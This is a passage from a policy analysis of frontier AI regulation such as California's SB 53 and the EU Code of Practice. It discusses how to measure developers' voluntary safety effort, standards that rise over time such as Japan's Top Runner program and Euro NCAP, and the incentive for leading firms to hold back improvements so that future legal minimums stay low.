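What counts as going beyond the minimum also changes over time, because a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once a company puts it in its official framework. Even if a practice isn't in the framework, a developer that quietly drops it but still publicly describes it as current may be violating SB 53's ban on misleading statements. The developer can avoid this by announcing that it has stopped.

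A researcher could count voluntary effort consistently by including whatever a developer may stop, with notice, without violating a statute. By that definition, everything in the table is at least partly voluntary. The researcher would have to treat the European rules separately, because a practice that goes far beyond California's law may be close to the minimum in Europe.

### Report cards

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies. These are the overall grades of five American developers:

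| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

No company got more than a D in either 2025 edition for existential safety, which concerns its plans for controlling AI that surpasses humans.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index shows a different trend. It scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about topics like training data, risks and the use of their models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in December 2025. Some of the drop is artificial, because the researchers had introduced new and often harder criteria and scored a different set of companies.

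All of these scores come from before SB 53 took effect, so they are a baseline and can't show whether the law led developers to do less. Relying on any single measure could be misleading, since one of the two indexes showed improvement and the other a decline over roughly the same period.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety information, and *Trust but Verify* describes generating evidence about AI risks as one of the law's main aims. The disclosure requirement will also distort later editions of the index. Because the index rewards disclosure, scores should rise even if developers do no more safety work. A developer could even cut its testing by a third and score higher than before, because it now has to publish a summary of the remaining tests.

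### Staff, money and computing power

Spending would be a more direct measure of effort, but developers rarely publish figures, and SB 53 doesn't require them to. The best-known figure is from OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received that share. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. No American law on frontier safety existed at the time, so this is an example of how far voluntary effort can fall without one.

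Even complete financial accounts would leave room for argument about whether a developer is doing more for safety. If it spends $100 million on safety out of a total of $2 billion one year, and $150 million out of $6 billion the next, its safety spending rises by half while safety's share of the total falls from 5% to 2.5%. Which figure matters depends on whether the danger grows with the company's spending. The developer also has to decide what counts as safety spending. Software that detects misuse protects the public, but it also keeps paying customers' accounts secure, and a company that wants to look careful can count its full cost as safety spending.

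### What a better test would look like

The simplest improvement is to compare developers that a law covers with developers that it doesn't. SB 53's revenue threshold creates both groups. Suppose the covered developers gave outside testers an average of 9 days with each new model before the law and 7 days afterward, while the uncovered ones went from 5 days to 4. Testing time fell by one day more in the covered group. If both groups would otherwise have changed equally, which is the usual assumption, the law reduced testing time by one day per model.

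In percentages, though, the two groups fell by 22% and 20%, so the apparent effect nearly disappears. The data don't show whether "equally" should mean by the same amount or by the same percentage. A researcher would have to check which one fit the years before the law, and choose before seeing the results.

The small number of developers is a harder problem. With three covered and three uncovered companies, there are 20 possible sets of three that could have the largest cuts, so the covered companies would be that set one time in 20 even if the law had no effect. No ranking could give stronger evidence of an effect than that. The groups also differ in more than size, and they influence each other. If smaller developers copy the leaders' frameworks, the law affects them too.

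A second comparison avoids some of these problems by looking at different risks within the same company. SB 53 covers help with biological weapons but not emotional dependence on chatbots. A new chief executive or a price war should affect work on both risks, whereas the law should mainly affect work on the first. But the law may also move staff from one to the other. If a developer moves one researcher from chatbot dependence to biological weapons risk, the gap between the two teams changes by two researchers while the total stays the same. The study would therefore have to report the change in each area as well as the difference between them.

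Companies also cross the revenue threshold at different times. Each crossing is a small experiment, and a shock such as the Hugging Face break-in is less likely to distort all of them in the same way. Companies can anticipate crossing the threshold, so the measurements should begin at least a year beforehand.

The most convincing sign of a de facto maximum would be developers that had been doing better than a specific legal figure and then moved to exactly that figure. Microsoft's switch from reviews every six months to reviews every twelve fits this pattern. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports will provide another test from January 2027. If several companies that used to report within a day began to wait until the third day, competition or a change in industry attitudes would be a poor explanation, because neither would account for the choice of 72 hours.

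Such a test needs records of how quickly developers reported incidents before the deadline applied, and of how much access they gave outside reviewers before the Illinois audits, which begin in 2028. In early December 2026, researchers had less than a month left to collect the incident records but more than a year to collect the access records.

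## Minimums that rise over time, and the incentive to hold back

A fixed minimum becomes easier to meet as technology improves, and in frontier AI it could become trivial within a few years. Legislators can avoid this by tying the minimum to the best current practice, so that it rises when the leading developers improve. But a leading developer that improves then raises the minimum it will have to meet itself, which gives it a reason to improve less or to keep quiet about its improvements.

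### How a minimum can keep up

The simplest way to make a minimum rise over time is to require the "state of the art" without defining it. EU data protection law, for example, requires companies to secure personal data, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. An encryption method that was good enough in 2018 may not be good enough now, even though the wording of the requirement has not changed. The drawback is that a company may not learn what the phrase means until a regulator or court disagrees with its interpretation.

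German law distinguishes several levels of technical standard. The "generally accepted rules of technology" are what most practitioners already do, while the "state of the art" includes advanced methods that are not yet common. Nuclear plants must meet the "state of science and technology", which can require a precaution that science shows to be necessary even if nobody can build it yet, in which case the plant doesn't get a license. A company can't weaken that standard much by hiding its best methods, because the standard depends on what scientists know about the danger.

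Pollution law often uses a formula instead. Under the US Clean Air Act, existing plants that emit toxic pollutants must at least match the average of the best-performing 12% of their industry, or of the best five plants if the industry has fewer than 30. New plants must match the best similar plant. The Environmental Protection Agency has to review these standards every eight years. Federal water pollution limits also depend on the best affordable technology, but officials still have to update them, and the agency went decades without substantially revising its 1985 limits for oil refineries.

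### Japan's Top Runner program

Japan had efficiency standards for appliances from 1980, but officials set them mostly by negotiating with industry and seldom revised them. Arakawa and Akimoto (2015), in *Assessment of the Japanese Energy Efficiency Standards Program*, say these standards achieved too little. In 1999 the government replaced them with Top Runner, which bases each new target on the best product on the market.

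*Top Runner Program* (2015), an official description, explains how officials and manufacturers set efficiency targets. They measure every product on sale, take the most efficient one in each category, and add the progress they expect by a target year three to ten years away. Each manufacturer must then meet the target on average across the products it sells, so it can still sell an inefficient model if it sells enough efficient ones. The process starts again as the target year approaches.

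The most efficient product doesn't always set the target. The committees leave out custom-made products, products that a company probably sells at a loss to improve its image, and technologies with a very small market share. According to Nordqvist's *The Top Runner policy concept* (2007), they may also disregard a leading model if it depends on a proprietary design. This protects rivals from a target they could meet only by buying a competitor's patent.

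Manufacturers mostly beat their targets. Siderius and Nakagami (2012), in *A MEPS is a MEPS is a MEPS*, compare the improvements that officials expected with what happened:

| Product | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators, 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Small air conditioners, 1997–2004 | 63% | 67.8% |
| Copying machines, 1997–2006 | 30.8% | 72.5% |
| Transformers, 1999 to 2006 or 2007 | 30.3% | 13.1% |

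(Transformers fell short because buyers shifted to larger ones.) These results are less impressive if the targets were too lax, which Siderius and Nakagami consider possible. Manufacturers sit on the committees that estimate future progress, and they have a reason to give pessimistic estimates, which would likely lead to easy targets.

Arakawa and Akimoto's figures for air conditioners show what happened between targets:

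| Period | Yearly improvement in average efficiency |
|---|---|
| Before the program, 1988–1998 | 0.9% |
| First target, 1999–2004 | 3.4% |
| Between targets, to 2005 | 0.2% |
| Second target, 2006–2010 | 2.6% |
| After the second target, 2010–2013 | 0.1% |

Efficiency rose by about 2% a year after 1999, more than twice the earlier rate, even with the pauses that make the industry look as if it did what the law required and then stopped. The pause between targets lasted only a year, and the main components were close to their technical limits by 2006. Arakawa and Akimoto also note that the most efficient models kept improving after 2010, while the average hardly moved. Those models would have stalled if manufacturers had been holding back their best technology to keep the next target low.

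Later increases also cost more. The first target had no detectable effect on prices, but the second raised them by about 19%. Arakawa and Akimoto warn that a third could burden the economy considerably. So a minimum tied to the best product can keep rising after further improvement is no longer worth the cost.

### Stars above the legal minimum

A public rating can reward companies for exceeding the law without forcing them to. Euro NCAP, a European organization backed by governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, has crash-tested cars since 1997 and now awards up to five stars. Volvo's S40 earned four stars for protecting its occupants within months of carmakers complaining, in the program's first year, that no car ever could.

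Euro NCAP makes its tests harder every few years, so a five-star car from 2013 may be much less safe than one from 2025. The rating can also make it easier to introduce a legal minimum later. Automatic emergency braking began to count toward the stars in 2014, eight years before EU law required it in new types of car.

The stars do reflect safety on the road. In 2010, Swedish researchers led by Anders Kullgren reported that people in five-star cars were 68% less likely to die in a crash than people in two-star cars, although the estimate was imprecise. This difference doesn't show how much of the improvement the ratings caused.

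Renault's electric Zoe shows the limits of a voluntary rating. It earned five stars in 2013 and none in 2021. Most of the drop came from harder tests, but Renault had also replaced a side airbag that protected the head and chest with one that protected only the chest. The law allowed the change, and the car had kept its five-star rating in the meantime.

Kubo, Watanabe and Kojima (2016), in *An Analysis of Air-Conditioner Regulation in Japan*, find that consumers respond more to labels that compare a product with its official target than to direct efficiency figures. If the government raises the target, a product that was 20% better than the old target may only just meet the new one. Its maker then has to improve the product to keep the same selling point.

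### When an improvement becomes a duty

The ratchet problem arises when a regulator responds to a company's good performance by demanding more. Suppose a developer invents a safety test and uses it only on the models where it is most useful, for a net benefit of 2 this year. If the regulator learns about the test, it will make the test mandatory for every model from next year, with full documentation, which will cost the developer 5 in total. The developer would then lose 3 overall, so it does better by keeping the test secret or not developing it.

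Small changes to the example can reverse this:

| Situation | Developer's net gain from showing the test |
|---|---|
| The duty costs the developer 5 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| The duty also costs a rival 8, and half of that returns to the developer as extra sales | 2 − 5 + 4 = +1 |
| The rival can copy the test, so the duty costs it only 2 | 2 − 5 + 1 = −2 |
| There is a 70% chance that the duty will come anyway | 2 − 0.3 × 5 = +0.5 |
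| The duty starts after four years instead of one | 4 × 2 − 5 = +3 |

A developer can gain by prompting regulators to impose the duty if its rivals would struggle more to comply, even though the duty considered alone is bad for the developer. A developer also has less reason to hide the test if others are likely to reveal something similar. Holding back works best for a company that is far ahead of everyone else, and regulators most need to see that company's methods.

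Delaying a higher minimum reduces the incentive to hold back, because the developer can benefit from going first before the higher minimum takes effect. Top Runner allowed an average of 5.6 years between setting a standard and the target year, according to Siderius and Nakagami. That would be far too slow for frontier AI, but a shorter delay would give the leading developer less reason to go first.

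Regulators can also reduce a leading company's influence on the minimum. If the minimum equals the best company's level, a leader that improves by 10 units raises its own future requirement by 10. If the minimum is the average of the best five companies' levels, the same improvement raises it by 2. However, averaging makes the minimum less demanding. The US Clean Air Act also rewarded early action directly. A plant that cut its toxic emissions by 90% before the agency proposed a standard could get six extra years to comply with it.

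### A leader that moves before the regulator

*Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, by Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, studies two companies, one with better products than the other. As in Ronnen's model, a minimum raises both companies' quality and total welfare. The result changes if the company with better products can commit to a quality level before the regulator writes the rule. In *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, also by Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, that commitment leads the regulator to set a weaker standard, and welfare falls.

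A worked illustration shows how this can happen. Take two companies that compete on price, with the same cost curves as in the earlier calculation for Ronnen's model. The regulator wants the highest minimum that the laggard can afford, because driving the laggard out would leave a monopoly:

| | Leader's quality | Laggard's quality | Welfare gain compared with no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.127 | 0.024 | None |
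| Regulator sets the minimum first | 0.132 | 0.048 | 0.0024 |
| Leader commits first | 0.122 | 0.047 | 0.0011 |

If the leader chooses a slightly lower quality, the two products are more alike and the laggard earns less. The laggard then can't afford to meet such a high minimum, so the regulator lowers it. The leader's profit is only about 1% higher than if the regulator had moved first, but more than half of the rule's benefit disappears. Because the leader expects regulation, it also chooses a lower quality than it would have with no rule at all.

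Lutz and colleagues conclude that long delays between a legislative mandate and the actual standard are dangerous, and that self-regulation may do less good than it seems. Both warnings could apply to AI, where voluntary frameworks came before the laws. But a framework is a weak commitment in the model's sense, because a developer can rewrite a policy much more easily than a company can change the quality of a product it has already invested in. Like Ronnen's model, this one also depends on customers who pay for quality, so it fits catastrophic risks poorly.

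### When the leader wants a stricter rule

*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) models innovation that customers don't care about. A regulator announces a standard, and companies invest in cheaper ways to meet it. Before the companies compete for sales, the regulator revises the standard, demanding more if compliance has become cheaper.

Puller compares this with a regulator that can commit to its original standard:

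| | Innovation if the regulator commits | Innovation if it can revise the standard | Share of the possible welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 0.12 | 0 | 98%, falling to 83% |
| Two companies | 0.10 | 0.08 | 100%, falling to 99% |

The single company stops innovating altogether, because any progress would only bring it a stricter rule. With two companies the loss is small, because each knows that if it holds back, the other can innovate and bring about a standard that costs the company that fell behind more.

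This protection depends on companies being unable to copy each other's innovations. If 40% of each company's innovation also benefits the other, innovation falls from 0.08 to 0.04, and at 80% it falls to 0. Part of this decline is due to ordinary free-riding rather than the ratchet, and would occur even with a fixed standard. The result is still discouraging for AI safety research, which does the most good when everyone can use it. Leaders have more to gain from rules that require a secure data center or an experienced security team, which rivals can't copy, than from rules that require a published test, which rivals can copy quickly.

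The outcome changes when companies' compliance costs differ. If one company's costs are moderately higher, the regulator may relax the standard to preserve competition. If they are much higher, the other company may innovate more than it would under a fixed standard, to drive its rival out. If they are higher still, the regulator gives up on regulating. Puller doesn't claim these results are general, because they depend on the cost and demand curves he chose.

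He does give real examples of leaders that seem to have wanted stricter rules. DuPont invested more than $400 million in substitutes for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and supported an international phaseout that smaller producers were badly prepared for. In 1991 the oil company Unocal showed California regulators that cleaner gasoline was affordable, without mentioning that it had applied for a patent. The state adopted a standard that overlapped with the patent, and courts later allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents per gallon from refiners that infringed it. Air quality may have improved in both cases, but a leader that helps write a standard may choose the one its rivals find hardest to meet, even if another would protect the public better.

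### How the AI rules change

The EU Code of Practice has the most ambitious wording. Its glossary defines best practice as what developers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks at a given time, and the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) points out that signatories must use state-of-the-art model evaluations, so this part of the minimum can rise between the AI Office's reviews of the text.

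Because the definition includes research, a university could in principle raise the requirement without any developer adopting its method. The Code also went beyond what the leading developers were doing from the start. According to AI Frontiers, no company's framework in July 2025 comprehensively covered all four of the Code's main risk categories. Both features make it harder for a single developer to keep the standard low by doing less. But much of the most advanced AI safety work happens inside the companies, and a regulator can't easily demand a method it doesn't know about.

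By contrast, the Code's security requirement, as Kodama and Chen describe it, makes developers choose which attackers to protect against based on their models' current and expected capabilities. The requirement rises with the danger, so a developer doesn't raise its own duty by inventing better security. But it may have a reason to understate what its models can do.

California's SB 53 has almost no mechanism for raising its minimum over time. Developers must review their frameworks every year, but they needn't make them stricter. They must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices, but the law doesn't require them to adopt any. From January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Those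 definitions determine which companies the law covers, not how much safety work they must do, and only the legislature can act on the recommendations. If a developer doubles its testing, the law doesn't require anyone to test that much in future, unless the developer writes that promise into its own framework.

ARI's federal blueprint includes a ratchet. A regulator would periodically update the minimum standards for every developer's framework, drawing on developers' commitments and research, government analysis, independent research, and examiners' findings inside the companies. The regulator could add risk categories but not remove existing ones. It could relax a technical requirement if safety science advanced, but could not accept a lower margin of safety than in the previous cycle. ARI acknowledges that a developer that demonstrates stronger measures could prompt stricter requirements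 in the next cycle.

This would stop the whole industry from backsliding together, which the state laws can't do, but it would also give the leading developer a stronger reason to hold back than those laws do. The blueprint partly counters this by having government examiners inspect developers' practices, since hiding a method from them would be harder than leaving it out of a publication. It also would have the regulator use its own judgment instead of averaging what companies do. Neither safeguard would help if a developer never invented the method. And nobody can yet reliably measure the "margin of safety" for risks such as loss of control, so it would be hard to know whether it had fallen.

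### Has any AI developer held back?

Nobody seems to have shown publicly that an AI developer held back a safety practice to keep a future legal minimum low. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because outsiders would rarely notice a test a company didn't develop or a method it didn't mention. Developers have also had little reason to hold back so far, because the American laws do almost nothing to raise their minimums as developers' practices improve, and European enforcement is only months old.

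The closest thing to a company admitting an incentive to hold back is Anthropic's explanation, described earlier, that its old policy discouraged it from announcing that a model had crossed a threshold. That incentive is similar, but Anthropic's duty came from its own promise and concerned what a model could do, not how well the company protected the public.

Carmakers are better evidence that companies sometimes hold back together. In 1969 the largest American manufacturers settled a lawsuit in which the government accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls, without admitting that they had. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. They had assured each other that none would compete by cleaning exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although the technology to do so was available.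 The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, but did not fine Daimler because it had revealed the cartel.

The European case is a very literal example of a minimum becoming a maximum, but the carmakers needed an illegal agreement to make that happen. If they had competed, at least one of them might have done more. It is also unclear whether they held back because of future rules, since doing less saved them money and space in the car.

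Frontier developers' public behavior mostly suggests that they are not holding back. They publish a good deal of safety research that regulators could turn into requirements, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for rules that would bind their rivals. This behavior fits Puller's model with several competitors better than the one with a single company, though it could also reflect a sincere wish to reduce the danger. It would be worrying if a developer used an effective safeguard on its own internal models but left it out of its framework and its talks with regulators. Only an insider or an auditor with access to the company's actual practices would be likely to find out.
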